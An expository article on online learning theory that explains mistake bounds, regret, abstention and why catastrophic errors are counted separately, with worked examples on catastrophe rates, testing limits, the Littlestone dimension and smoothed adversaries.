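# Mistake bounds, abstention and separate counts of catastrophic errors in online learning

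## What it means to count catastrophes separately from reward

In online learning, a branch of machine learning theory, a learner acts over a long sequence of rounds while it is still learning, and every error counts. Most of the theory is about keeping the average of these errors small. An average is unsuitable for errors that can't be made up for later. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot compensate for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards. In a smaller line of work, researchers therefore try to bound the number of such errors, or the chance of ever making one, as a separate quantity. The difficulty is what the learner must know beforehand, and what it must give up, for any such bound to be possible.

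### The online protocol

Take a controller that guards a company's computer systems. Requests reach it one at a time (delete these records, send this message, pay this invoice), and it must run or decline each of them. Shalev-Shwartz (2012), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, sets out the standard protocol, which in this case goes as follows:

1. A request arrives, with a description of what it would do. This is the input.
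2. The controller runs the operation or declines it.
3. The controller finds out whether the operation was safe.
4. It pays a loss of 1 if it ran a dangerous operation or declined a safe one, and a loss of 0 otherwise.

A wrong answer is a mistake, and the number of rounds, T, is the horizon. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) explains why errors are more serious when software acts instead of only answering questions. Someone can correct a chatbot's misstatement, but an agent with access to tools can delete a record or commit a payment, and an early action of this kind also leaves fewer corrections available later. Step 3 also assumes more feedback than a controller may get, since one that declines an operation will often never learn what would have happened. In Liaw and Plaut's model, where the agent either commits to an existing policy or abstains, abstaining gives a reward of exactly zero and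 reveals nothing.

A learner can use past rounds to predict future ones only if the two are related. The relation usually comes from a hypothesis class, a set of candidate rules that the learner knows from the start. For example, a class might contain, for each k, the rule "an operation is dangerous if it moves more than k dollars". The problem is realizable if some rule in the class gives the right answer in every round. A mistake bound may then be possible, which is a limit on the total number of mistakes that holds however long the sequence runs and whoever picks the inputs.

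Where no rule fits perfectly, the learner has to settle for low regret. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of a reference policy on the same inputs. In the classical setting, the reference policy is the best single rule in the class. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the average regret per round goes to zero.

Even low regret requires some restriction on the environment, by an argument that Shalev-Shwartz credits to Thomas Cover. Suppose the class contains only two rules, "everything is safe" and "everything is dangerous", and an adversary waits for each answer and then declares the opposite to be true. The learner is wrong in all T rounds. Whichever rule agrees with the majority of the declared answers is wrong at most T/2 times, so the regret is at least T/2. Realizability prevents this because the adversary's answers must all follow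 one rule in the class. Randomization also prevents it, provided that the adversary has to fix the true answer before it sees the learner's coin toss. For a finite class of N rules, a randomized learner can then keep its expected regret below the square root of (T ln N)/2.

It also matters where the inputs come from. In the random setting, each input is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. In the adversarial setting, any input may come next, and the choice may depend on everything the learner has done so far, as when spammers adapt to a filter. The term "adversarial" covers every case in which we prefer to assume nothing about the inputs, even if no enemy is choosing them. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, point out that the two settings differ greatly even when the problem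 is realizable. Suppose the controller is looking for an unknown limit k, which can be any real number. With random inputs, the range of possible limits soon shrinks, and new requests rarely fall inside it. An adversary can keep the controller making mistakes forever by placing every new request inside that range and making each answer wrong, since some limit will still fit everything seen so far.

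### What a total conceals

A learner with sublinear regret may keep making serious errors forever, because its average regret can shrink to zero while its total regret grows without limit. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) object to the standard goal of sublinear regret for this reason in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, arguing that it implicitly assumes catastrophe is impossible.

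Summing can also hide a catastrophe, even over a short horizon. Suppose a controller earns 1 for each safe operation it runs, earns nothing for an operation it declines, and loses 100 if it wipes a customer's only database. Over 1,000 requests, one controller runs 900 safe operations, declines 99 and wipes one database, for a score of 800. A second, more cautious controller runs 800 safe operations, declines 200 and wipes nothing, and it also scores 800. Their total rewards are equal, though the customer would surely prefer the second controller.

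Heavily penalizing catastrophes within the reward can greatly increase the number of trials a learner needs. *Online Learning 2*, a post that develops an idea from the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, defines reward and catastrophic risk separately for each candidate policy, then combines them into one payoff. A low tolerance for risk gives the risk an enormous weight, so the payoff has an enormous range. Because dangerous inputs are rare, a standard algorithm that compares policies by sampling then needs an enormous number of trials. The post proposes sampling from a guess about where the danger lies. This helps only if the guess is partly right and the learner can first explore in simulation, where a catastrophe hurts nobody.

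Liaw and Plaut trace the problem to an assumption that most of the theory makes without comment, that rewards are bounded. If the loss from any single action is limited, enough good rounds will always make up for it, so a learner can try everything once and still recover. Their model keeps only the upper bound. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, because gains tend to level off and losses need not.

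Regret can still be a good measure in some settings. In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that average performance is all one needs when each decision matters little. If the inputs change, the system does badly until its operators retrain it on the new data, but its mistakes in the meantime do little harm. He compares this to a regret bound. The argument works for a controller that sorts temporary files but not for one that can wipe the payroll, because the damage may be done before the first retraining.

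### Catastrophes as a count of their own

Christiano had made the separation explicit some years earlier in *Learning with catastrophes*, first posted on 28 May 2016. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we will not let it happen "even a single time". His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. An agent goes through a series of episodes, each producing a transcript of observations and actions and a reward between 0 and 1. A judge, whom Christiano calls an oracle, can mark a transcript as catastrophic, but should do so only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and the observations were plausible ones that people had a right to expect it to handle. The agent fails if it produces even one catastrophic transcript in real operation. Christiano measures its performance by the probability of such a failure and,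 separately, by the total reward assuming there is none, so a higher reward cannot make up for a higher probability of failure.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell instead define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors, crashed robotic vehicles and discriminatory sentencing. The two definitions can classify the same error differently, since a deleted scratch file may be unrecoverable but unimportant. Under either definition, the mathematics requires that later success not cancel the harm, so a catastrophe here is an error whose harm cannot be repaired or offset by later good performance. Wiping the only copy of a database is a catastrophe, while declining a harmless report that someone can request again tomorrow is an ordinary mistake.

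With catastrophes out of the total, a guarantee can put a limit on each of these:

- catastrophes, or the probability of ever having one, which is the natural quantity where the first would end everything;
- ordinary mistakes;
- abstentions, the rounds in which the learner declines to predict or act;
- queries, the requests for help to a mentor, a supervisor who shows the action they would take.

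The counts of abstentions and queries are needed because a catastrophe count means little alone. A controller that declines every request never wipes a database, and one that asks a careful supervisor about every request does no worse than the supervisor. Neither has learned anything, but this shows only in the number of abstentions and queries.

In many applications an abstention also does less harm than an error. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, mention content moderation, where an abstention can trigger a conservative default rule, and medical diagnosis, where it can send the case to a human. The theorist chooses which errors and abstentions to count. Yu and Blanchard, like Blanchard and colleagues, study a model in which an adversary inserts its own inputs into a random stream. They count wrong predictions in all rounds but abstentions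 only in rounds the adversary left untouched, so the learner can abstain on an inserted input without penalty. The learner never finds out which inputs were inserted, so it cannot work out how many of its abstentions count.

One could still merge the counts into a single score by fixing an exchange rate, such as a hundred queries to one unit of regret. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) consider doing this for regret and queries but decide against it because it is unclear what the rate should be. They instead require the learner to do well on both.

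### The Heaven or Hell problem

Counting catastrophes separately from reward does not prevent them. A learner with no prior knowledge has to find out which actions are catastrophic, and the direct way is to try them.

Marcus Hutter gave an early, minimal example of the difficulty in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). It has two actions, 0 and 1, and two possible environments. In one environment, choosing 0 in the first round brings a reward of 1 in every round from then on, and choosing 1 brings a reward of 0 forever. In the other environment, the rewards are reversed. A learner that knows which environment it is in collects a total reward of T over T rounds, but for a learner that doesn't know, either first choice leads to no reward in one of the two environments.

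Choosing at random does not help much. If the learner picks action 1 with probability p, it lands in hell with probability p in one environment and 1 − p in the other. The larger of these is at least one half, so its expected regret in the worse environment is at least T/2. Liaw and Plaut describe a variant in which one action has unbounded positive reward and the other unbounded negative reward, and the learner can again only guess.

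Assuming realizability was enough to defeat Cover's adversary, but it doesn't help here because the problem is already realizable, with two hypotheses, one of which is true. A learner that chooses wrongly immediately discovers which hypothesis is true and never needs to make another mistake, so its mistake bound is 1, but that one mistake is the catastrophe. Adding a safe third action that gives no reward wouldn't be enough either, because a learner that always took it would avoid hell but also give up all T units of reward in heaven.

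Hutter proposes changing the scoring instead. He would follow the learner along its own history and count the wrong first choice as one wrong decision, not as a loss of T. He finds this fairer because the learner had too little information to choose correctly. That seems right as a judgment of blame, but it fails as a standard of safety. As Plaut and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper, all actions are equally good once the learner is in hell, so it behaves optimally from then on and meets the standard.

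Christiano's framework excludes the problem by assuming that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, no matter what nature does. In Heaven or Hell, each environment has a safe first action, but no action is safe in both. A commenter on the post called the assumption somewhat strong. If the environment can do anything computable and the judge looks only at outcomes, then for any outcome the judge would call catastrophic, some environment produces it whatever the agent does. The assumption therefore requires either limits on the environment or a judge who also looks at the agent's decisions. The second option seems closer to Christiano's condition that the agent must have made a bad decision, though it shifts the guarantee from "no disaster happens" towards "the agent never knowingly causes one".

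Much of the literature avoids the dilemma by assuming that every error is recoverable, for instance because someone periodically resets the learner to its starting point. If some errors are irrecoverable, there are three other ways to resolve the dilemma. Someone who knows which action is safe can tell the learner before it acts. The problem can be structured so that what was safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. Or the learner can have a known safe action to fall back on whenever it is unsure.

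These work best in combination. A learner with a mentor still has to decide when to ask, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell use similarity between inputs for that. Liaw and Plaut have no mentor and combine the same kind of similarity structure with a safe action. Christiano's judge is an unusual kind of help because the agent cannot consult it during a real episode. The judge works before the first episode and between later ones, and it can assess invented transcripts as well as real ones. With unlimited access to the judge, one could prepare for each episode by running the agent in every possible environment, adding each catastrophic transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeating this until none remained. Christiano notes that this process ends for a competent agent but that the search takes exponential time, and he suggests replacing the search with a second learner that looks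 for situations in which the first one fails.

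## Why a low catastrophe rate still allows unlimited catastrophes

When catastrophes are counted separately, a guarantee can limit their rate per round, their expected number over a whole run, or the chance that even one occurs. These are equal in a single round, but they can differ greatly over a long run.

### Rate, expected count and the chance of none

Suppose the controller runs a dangerous operation with probability one in a million in every round, whatever happened before. Over a billion rounds, the expected number of catastrophes is 1,000. The probability of having none in T rounds is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^T. This is about 37% for a million rounds and about e^−1000 for a billion, a number with more than 400 zeros after the decimal point.

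A small expected number of catastrophes guarantees a small chance of having any. The probability of at least one catastrophe is at most the expected number, because every run with a catastrophe has a count of at least 1. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this inequality for unsafe states, where the chance of entering one is at most the expected number of visits. An expected count of 0.01 therefore leaves at least a 99% chance of no catastrophe.

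The reverse doesn't hold. A second controller might have a one-in-a-million chance of containing a flaw that makes it wipe a database in every round, and otherwise be perfectly safe. Like the first controller, it has a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe in any given round and an expected count of 1,000 over a billion rounds, but its chance of never having a catastrophe is 99.9999%.

Sublinear regret limits the rate of errors, but their total can still grow without limit. If the reference policy makes no errors, the learner's regret equals its number of errors. Regret of order √T, which is typical of the randomized learners described earlier, permits about 31,600 errors in a billion rounds (32 per million) and a million errors in a trillion rounds (one per million). A particular learner may make far fewer errors than its bound permits, but the bound gives no reason to expect that.

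### Two falling schedules

The risk may not stay fixed, since a learner should become safer with experience. But the expected total number of catastrophes stays finite only if the risk falls fast enough.

Let the risk in round t be 1/(t + 1), so that it is a half in the first round, a third in the second and a quarter in the third. The chance of getting through round t is t/(t + 1), and the chance of getting through all T rounds is

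1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1),

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. This goes to zero, and after a billion rounds it is about one in a billion. If the controller keeps operating after each catastrophe, the expected number is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T + 1), which is roughly ln T − 0.42. For a billion rounds that makes about 20. The average risk over the run is then only 20 in a billion, yet every tenfold extension of the run adds another 2.3 expected catastrophes.

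Now suppose the risk in round t is 1/(t + 1)², so the first three risks are 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe in round t is 1 − 1/(t + 1)², which equals t/(t + 1) × (t + 2)/(t + 1). Over T rounds, the left-hand factors again multiply to 1/(T + 1), and the right-hand factors multiply to (T + 2)/2. The chance of no catastrophe is therefore (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)), which falls towards one half as T grows but always stays above it. The expected number of catastrophes over an endless run is π²/6 − 1, or about 0.64.

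Nobody would deploy a controller with an initial risk of a half or a quarter, so the last two rows of this table start the same two schedules where the risk has fallen to one in a million.

| Risk in round t | Expected catastrophes in a billion rounds | Chance of none in a billion rounds | Chance of none in an endless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 20 | one in a billion | 0 |
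| 1/(t + 1)² | 0.64 | just over 50% | 50% |
| 1/(t + 999,999) | 7 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 999)² | 0.001 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

On the first day of operation nobody could tell the first controller in the table from the last two.

### The finite-sum condition

Let p_t be the risk of a catastrophe in round t given that none has happened yet, and assume that each p_t is below 1. The chance of never having a catastrophe is then above zero exactly when the sum p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + … is finite.

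Since 1 − p is never more than e^−p, the chance of getting through T rounds without a catastrophe is at most e^−(p_1 + … + p_T), which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the risks after some round add up to less than one half, so the chance of a catastrophe after that round is also less than one half. The chance of reaching that round safely is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so the chance of never having a catastrophe is positive. The argument doesn't assume that the rounds are independent, because each p_t is already conditional on the past. Plaut and colleagues rely on the same fact when they require the total chance of catastrophe, and not only the average, to go to zero.

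The sum of the risks can be finite but still large. If the risk in round t is 1/t^1.01, starting from the second round, the risks add up to about 100, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is below e^−99.

If a catastrophe doesn't end the run, the Borel–Cantelli lemmas give conditions under which catastrophes eventually stop or continue forever. If the probabilities of catastrophe in each round have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many catastrophes occur, whether or not the rounds are independent. If the sum is infinite and the rounds are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many occur.

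The second statement can fail if the rounds are not independent. The controller with the one-in-a-million flaw has the same risk in every round, so its risks have an infinite sum, but it will almost certainly never cause a catastrophe. A learner's rounds are rarely independent either, since what it does in each round depends on what it learned in earlier ones. Paul Lévy's extension covers this case by using the risk of each round given everything that has happened so far. With probability 1, catastrophes continue forever if these conditional risks have an infinite sum, and eventually stop if the sum is finite.

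Even a guarantee of finitely many catastrophes is weaker than a mistake bound, because the total can differ from run to run and has no limit fixed in advance.

### Constraints on expected cost

Much research on safe learning uses reinforcement learning, in which the learner's actions change the situation it faces next. The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process. The designer assigns each step a cost as well as a reward, and the learner must maximize its reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit. Wachi and colleagues count this model among the most popular, partly because cost has the same mathematical form as reward.

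Such a limit is often a rate. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the constrained quantity as the long-run average cost per step. If a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, a limit of one in a million allows 1,000 catastrophes in a billion steps. Even a limit of zero allows catastrophes to continue forever if their total grows more slowly than the number of steps.

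Other versions limit the expected total cost of an episode, after which the environment resets. This limit is a rate per episode, and it doesn't show how unevenly the cost is spread across episodes. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy with a budget of 25 per episode that has zero cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, so it meets the constraint. They then trained simulated robots with five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, using the same budget for each 1,000-step episode. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average, but one algorithm had an average cost of 19, within the budget, and still averaged 139 in its worst episodes. On navigation tasks with many hazards, tightening the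 constraints made the robots nearly useless before it made the worst episodes acceptable, though on some locomotion tasks the robots could be both safe and effective.

The constraint itself, rather than poor training, can cause this unevenness. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example in which an agent can either stop or repeat an action that brings one unit of reward and one of damage. If its expected damage may be at most 5, the optimal policy repeats the action with probability 5/6 each time. The agent then does more than 5 units of damage in a third of episodes, and 20 or more in about 3% of them. If the damage must instead stay at or below 5 with probability 1, the agent does exactly 5 units in every episode and earns the same expected reward.

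The problem comes from setting the limit per step or per episode and then running many steps or episodes, not from using an expectation. A limit of 0.01 expected catastrophes over an entire deployment would be a strong guarantee, since it keeps the chance of even one to at most 1%. A joint chance constraint, which limits the probability of entering any unsafe state during an episode, has the same weakness as other per-episode limits. If each episode independently has a 1% chance of entering an unsafe state, the chance of getting through 1,000 episodes safely is about 0.004%.

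When an agent has to learn its constraints, theorists add up its violations over all episodes. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) uses both a plain sum, in which very safe episodes can offset earlier violations, and a stricter sum, which counts only the excess over the limit and so prevents this offsetting. But even the stricter sum is only guaranteed to be sublinear, which means that it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the permitted total has no ceiling. Some algorithms achieve zero violation, but they start from a policy that the designer already knows is safe.

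### An error rate that holds after every round

Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, prove a much firmer rate guarantee. In their medical screening example, patients arrive one at a time, each with features such as temperature and blood oxygen. The hospital either pays for a test, which reveals whether the patient is sick, or makes a prediction without one. An algorithm is (α, δ)-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fraction of patients misclassified so far is at most α after every round up to the horizon T. This prevents errors from clustering at the start. With α = 0.05, the first error can come no earlier than the 20th patient and the second no earlier than the 40th.

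The guarantee depends on strong assumptions about the patients. Their features must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which may be unknown but must be fairly evenly spread. The probability of sickness must follow a logistic model, rising along an S-shaped curve as a weighted sum of the features increases. A hospital that knew the distribution and the weights would test the patients whose chance of sickness is close to 50% and predict whether the others are sick.

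The algorithm, SCOUT, estimates the weights from patients tested in even-numbered rounds and the distribution from everyone who arrives in odd-numbered rounds. It then widens the band of patients it tests to allow for errors in these estimates. Baharav and colleagues prove that SCOUT is (α, δ)-safe and needs only about √T more tests than the fully informed hospital, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem.

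A limit on the expected error rate would have been weaker. In the simulations, the informed hospital's error rate fluctuates around α and often exceeds it, while SCOUT's never does. SCOUT's error rate starts far below α and climbs towards it, as an efficient algorithm's should, because making fewer errors than allowed means running unnecessary tests. But the total number of errors among T patients then approaches αT. With α = 0.05, one of the values in the simulations, that is 50 million errors in a billion patients.

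The number of tests also grows without limit, because even the informed hospital tests a fixed fraction of patients, and SCOUT adds its √T term to that. With α = 0.05, the fraction is at least about 81%, because as the paper scales the model, even the clearest case has a 27% chance of turning out the other way. Setting α below 1/T would turn the limit on the rate into a limit on the count, because a single error would exceed it. But as α approaches zero, the hospital has to test everyone, because the features don't determine who is sick and learning can't remove the risk of an untested prediction.

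The guarantee has two further gaps that would matter if some of these errors were catastrophic. It can fail with probability up to δ, and in those runs nothing limits the number of errors. Sending a sick patient home also counts the same as quarantining a healthy one, though Baharav and colleagues suggest separate limits for the two errors as an extension.

### What testing can certify

Where no theorem applies, developers have to rely on testing. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, it passes n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. That probability is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After n trials without a failure, developers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule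 of three" to surgeons who reported a series of operations with no complications.

The rule requires a very large number of trials for long deployments. Keeping the expected number of catastrophes to 0.01 over a billion rounds requires a rate of one in 100 billion. Supporting that rate at 95% confidence takes 300 billion trials without a failure, which is 300 times the number of rounds in the deployment. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474 billion trials.

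Tests of language models are much smaller than this. The largest set of prompts reviewed in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) has 2,100. If none of them produces a harmful answer, the upper limit on the rate is 0.14%, which would still allow 1.4 million harmful answers over a billion similar prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts would get a perfect score on a popular set of 313 prompts 73% of the time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes test sets of billions of queries as intractable and extrapolates from smaller ones. This requires fewer trials but assumes that the rarest behaviours continue the pattern of the less rare ones.

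Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how confident an observer can be that a program will keep running without failure. If the observer has no prior opinion about the program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). It therefore has a 50% chance of lasting as long again. By this formula, a 99% chance of a billion safe rounds requires 99 billion safe rounds beforehand, which is within an order of magnitude of the 300 billion above.

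Applied to a learner, with rounds in place of hours, their formula gives a probability of 1/(t₀ + 1) that the next round fails after t₀ rounds without failure. This is almost exactly the 1/(t + 1) schedule. A record without failures therefore lowers the risk one should assign to the next round, but never fast enough for the risks to have a finite sum. Confidence that the sum is finite has to come from something else, such as knowledge of how the system works or how its environment is structured.

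Learning from failures doesn't automatically help either. Littlewood and Strigini report test data from a command and control system whose developers tried to repair the program after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The number of failures grew roughly with the square root of testing time, much as √T regret would allow. Littlewood and Strigini attribute the diminishing returns to the order in which faults appear. Frequent faults show up early, so later repairs remove rarer ones and improve the program less.

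### When a rate is good enough

A low catastrophe rate is sufficient if the deployment is short enough. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, the probability of at least one such failure is then about 0.1. The rate is acceptable because the fleet is eventually retired. A controller with a one in 100 million risk of catastrophe per request has an expected 0.01 catastrophes if it handles only a million requests. But that million has to include the requests handled by every copy of the controller and every successor with the same risk, because replacing a system does not reset the total.

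A falling rate is sufficient if the risks have a small, finite sum and there is good reason to believe they do. One possible reason is evidence that the system has no dangerous faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, distinguish evidence for this "probability of perfection", the probability that no such fault exists, from evidence that failures are rare. If there is a 99% probability that a controller has no such fault, its chance of never having a catastrophe is at least 99%, no matter how long it runs. They also note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, but that it is then uncertain whether the simulation and the program that judges its results can be trusted.

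The other possible reason is that the system can make only a finite number of errors. In Littlewood and Strigini's simplest model, a program starts with a finite number of faults, and each failure leads to a repair that removes one. The total number of failures can then never exceed the number of faults, even if the program runs forever. This limit no longer holds if a repair introduces a new fault, which hardly anyone had tried to model as of 1993.

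## Mistake bounds without abstention

A mistake bound limits the number of errors a learner can make. Each mistake rules out some of the candidate rules, so for certain classes of rules the learner can make only finitely many mistakes.

### Littlestone's model and the halving algorithm

Littlestone (1988) set out the standard model for mistake bounds in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*. The model uses the online protocol described earlier, in the realizable case. The possible answers are 0 and 1, and an adversary may choose the inputs.

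The halving algorithm has a mistake bound for any finite class of rules. It keeps a version space, which is the set of rules that agree with every correct answer revealed so far. It predicts the answer that most of these rules give, then deletes the rules that were wrong.

Suppose the controller knows that an operation is dangerous if it moves more than k dollars, where k is one of the eight limits 1,000, 2,000, … , 8,000. The true limit is 1,000, and the controller runs the operation if the vote is tied. An adversary can then send these three requests:

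| Request | Limits under which it is safe | Limits under which it is dangerous | Limits left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,500 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 |
| $2,500 | 3,000 and 4,000 | 1,000 and 2,000 | 1,000 and 2,000 |
| $1,500 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The controller runs all three and is wrong each time, but the results identify the limit, so it will never make another mistake. No sequence of requests could have caused a fourth. Whenever the algorithm makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining rules were also wrong, and removing them cuts the list to half its size or less. The true rule is never removed. A class of N rules can therefore cause at most log₂ N mistakes, so at most 3 for eight rules and 19 for a million.

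This bound depends on the majority vote. A controller that always used the highest limit still possible would also learn from its mistakes, but it would make seven of them on requests for $7,500, $6,500 and so on down to $1,500.

Halving is often impractical because the list of possible rules is too long. Suppose each operation has 10,000 yes-or-no features and is dangerous if it has any of five particular ones. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose the five. Halving would make at most 59 mistakes, but it would have to keep track of all those rules. Littlestone's algorithm, Winnow, instead keeps one weight per feature and changes weights only after a mistake. It makes at most 134 mistakes on this problem, and no deterministic algorithm can guarantee fewer than 50.

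### The Littlestone dimension

The number of rules is only a rough guide to how many mistakes are unavoidable. If exactly one of a million possible requests is dangerous, there are a million rules, but the halving algorithm makes at most one mistake. The exact number of unavoidable mistakes comes from what Littlestone called a mistake tree. Each branching point holds an input, and its two branches stand for the two possible answers. All paths from the root to a leaf must be equally long, and for each path, some rule in the class must agree with all the answers along it. The Littlestone dimension, d, is the depth of the deepest such tree.

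For the eight limits, the first branching point is the request for $4,500. The next level has the requests for $2,500 and $6,500, and the last has those for $1,500, $3,500, $5,500 and $7,500. Each of the eight paths ends at a different limit, so the depth is 3. The class with one dangerous request has dimension 1.

An adversary can force d mistakes on any deterministic learner. It presents the input at the top of the tree, declares the learner's answer wrong, follows the branch for the opposite answer, and repeats this until it reaches the bottom. Some rule fits every answer on that path. Because the learner is predictable, the adversary could have worked out the path beforehand and fixed the rule at the start. If the learner randomizes its answers, an adversary that picks a path at random still causes d/2 mistakes on average, as Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz point out in *Agnostic Online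 Learning*.

Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most d mistakes on a class of dimension d. It splits the remaining rules into those that answer 0 and those that answer 1, and chooses the answer whose group has the larger dimension. The two groups cannot both have dimension d, because joining their trees under the current input would give a tree of depth d + 1. So the smaller dimension is at most d − 1. A mistake leaves the learner with the group of smaller dimension. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one, which can happen at most d times.

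Littlestone gives a class of nine rules on which the Standard Optimal Algorithm does better than halving. Five of the rules each label one input dangerous, a different input for each rule. The other four all label a sixth input dangerous, and each gives a different one of the four possible labelings of two more inputs. When the sixth input arrives, halving predicts that it is safe, because five of the nine rules label it safe. If that is wrong, halving can make two more mistakes on the four remaining rules, for a total of three. The Standard Optimal Algorithm predicts that the input is dangerous, because the four rules that label it dangerous have dimension 2 and the other five have dimension 1. If that is wrong, it can make only one more mistake, for a total of two.

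### Where the bound becomes infinite

When inputs are random, the VC dimension, rather than the Littlestone dimension, determines how hard a class is to learn. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, but it can be far smaller. For example, limits on a payment have VC dimension 1, since no limit makes a large payment safe and a smaller one dangerous. But eight limits have Littlestone dimension 3, and 2ⁿ limits have Littlestone dimension n.

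If the limit can be any real number between 0 and 1, the dimension is infinite, so the adversary described earlier can make the learner wrong in every round, provided it can use inputs of unlimited precision. If payments come in whole cents up to $10,000, there are about a million limits, and the halving algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes. Rounding helps less when a class is complicated as well as large, because its dimension may be enormous even if it is finite.

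Knowing the inputs in advance doesn't restore a finite bound either. Hanneke, Moran and Shafer (2023), in *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning*, study an adversary that must announce the whole sequence of n inputs before the first round. They prove that only three outcomes are possible:

- If the VC dimension is infinite, the adversary can force a mistake in all n rounds.
- If the VC dimension is finite but the Littlestone dimension is infinite, the number of mistakes grows like log n.
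- If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the number of mistakes has a fixed limit.

Real-valued limits have the second outcome. The adversary announces 1/2, then 1/4 and 3/4, then the odd eighths, and so on. Each level contains exactly one input inside the range of limits still possible, so the adversary can force one mistake per level, but each level has twice as many inputs as the one before. The learner can guarantee no more mistakes than this, because n inputs divide the possible limits into only n + 1 groups, and it can apply halving to the groups. For a billion announced inputs, the worst case is exactly 29 mistakes.

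### The smooth adversary

Some models require the adversary to draw its inputs at random from a distribution that isn't too concentrated, rather than choose them directly. *Online Learning* (2011) introduced such an adversary, with real-valued thresholds as the motivating example. The version now in use has a fixed base distribution and a parameter σ between 0 and 1. The adversary picks a new distribution in every round, based on everything that has happened so far, but it may not make any set of inputs more than 1/σ times as likely as under the base distribution. In *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*, Block, Dagan and colleagues (2022) describe this as a scale between two familiar settings. At σ = 1 the inputs are independent draws from the base distribution, and as σ approaches 0 the adversary becomes unrestricted.

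If the baseline distribution of payments is uniform between $0 and $10,000 and σ = 0.01, the adversary can put every payment inside a band $100 wide, but at most 1% of them inside a band $1 wide. Block and Simchowitz (2022), in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning for Generalized Linear Functions*, consider a learner that keeps track of the range where the limit could still lie and uses its midpoint. The learner can be wrong only about a payment inside that range, and each mistake at least halves the range. After seven mistakes the range is less than $100 wide, and from then on each mistake also halves the greatest chance of a mistake that the adversary can impose. The wait for the next mistake therefore roughly doubles each time, and the total number of mistakes over T rounds grows like log(T/σ). In this example, that is roughly 37 mistakes in a billion rounds and 47 in a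 trillion.

The expected number of mistakes grows without limit, because the risk of a mistake in round t falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for the risks to have a finite sum. Block and Simchowitz prove that no learner can avoid this growth for linear rules, which classify an input by a weighted sum of its features.

Plaut and colleagues prove a similar bound for every class of finite VC dimension d. The expected number of mistakes is at most of order d log T + 1/σ. The proof first replaces the class with a list of at most (41T)^d rules, chosen so that every rule in the class has a stand-in on the list that differs from it with probability at most 1/T under the base distribution. A smooth adversary can raise that probability to at most 1/(σT), so over T rounds the true rule's stand-in makes at most 1/σ mistakes on average. The learner then runs a standard algorithm for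 finite classes on the list. Its expected mistakes are at most 1.58 times the sum of the best listed rule's mistakes and the natural logarithm of the list's length. With d = 1 and σ = 0.01, this bound is 197 expected mistakes in a billion rounds and 208 in a trillion.

This learner doesn't need to know σ, but it needs the horizon and the base distribution. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (2024) shows that if the learner doesn't know the base distribution, a smooth adversary can force an average of at least one mistake per 24 rounds during roughly the first 4d/σ rounds, even if some rule fits the data perfectly.

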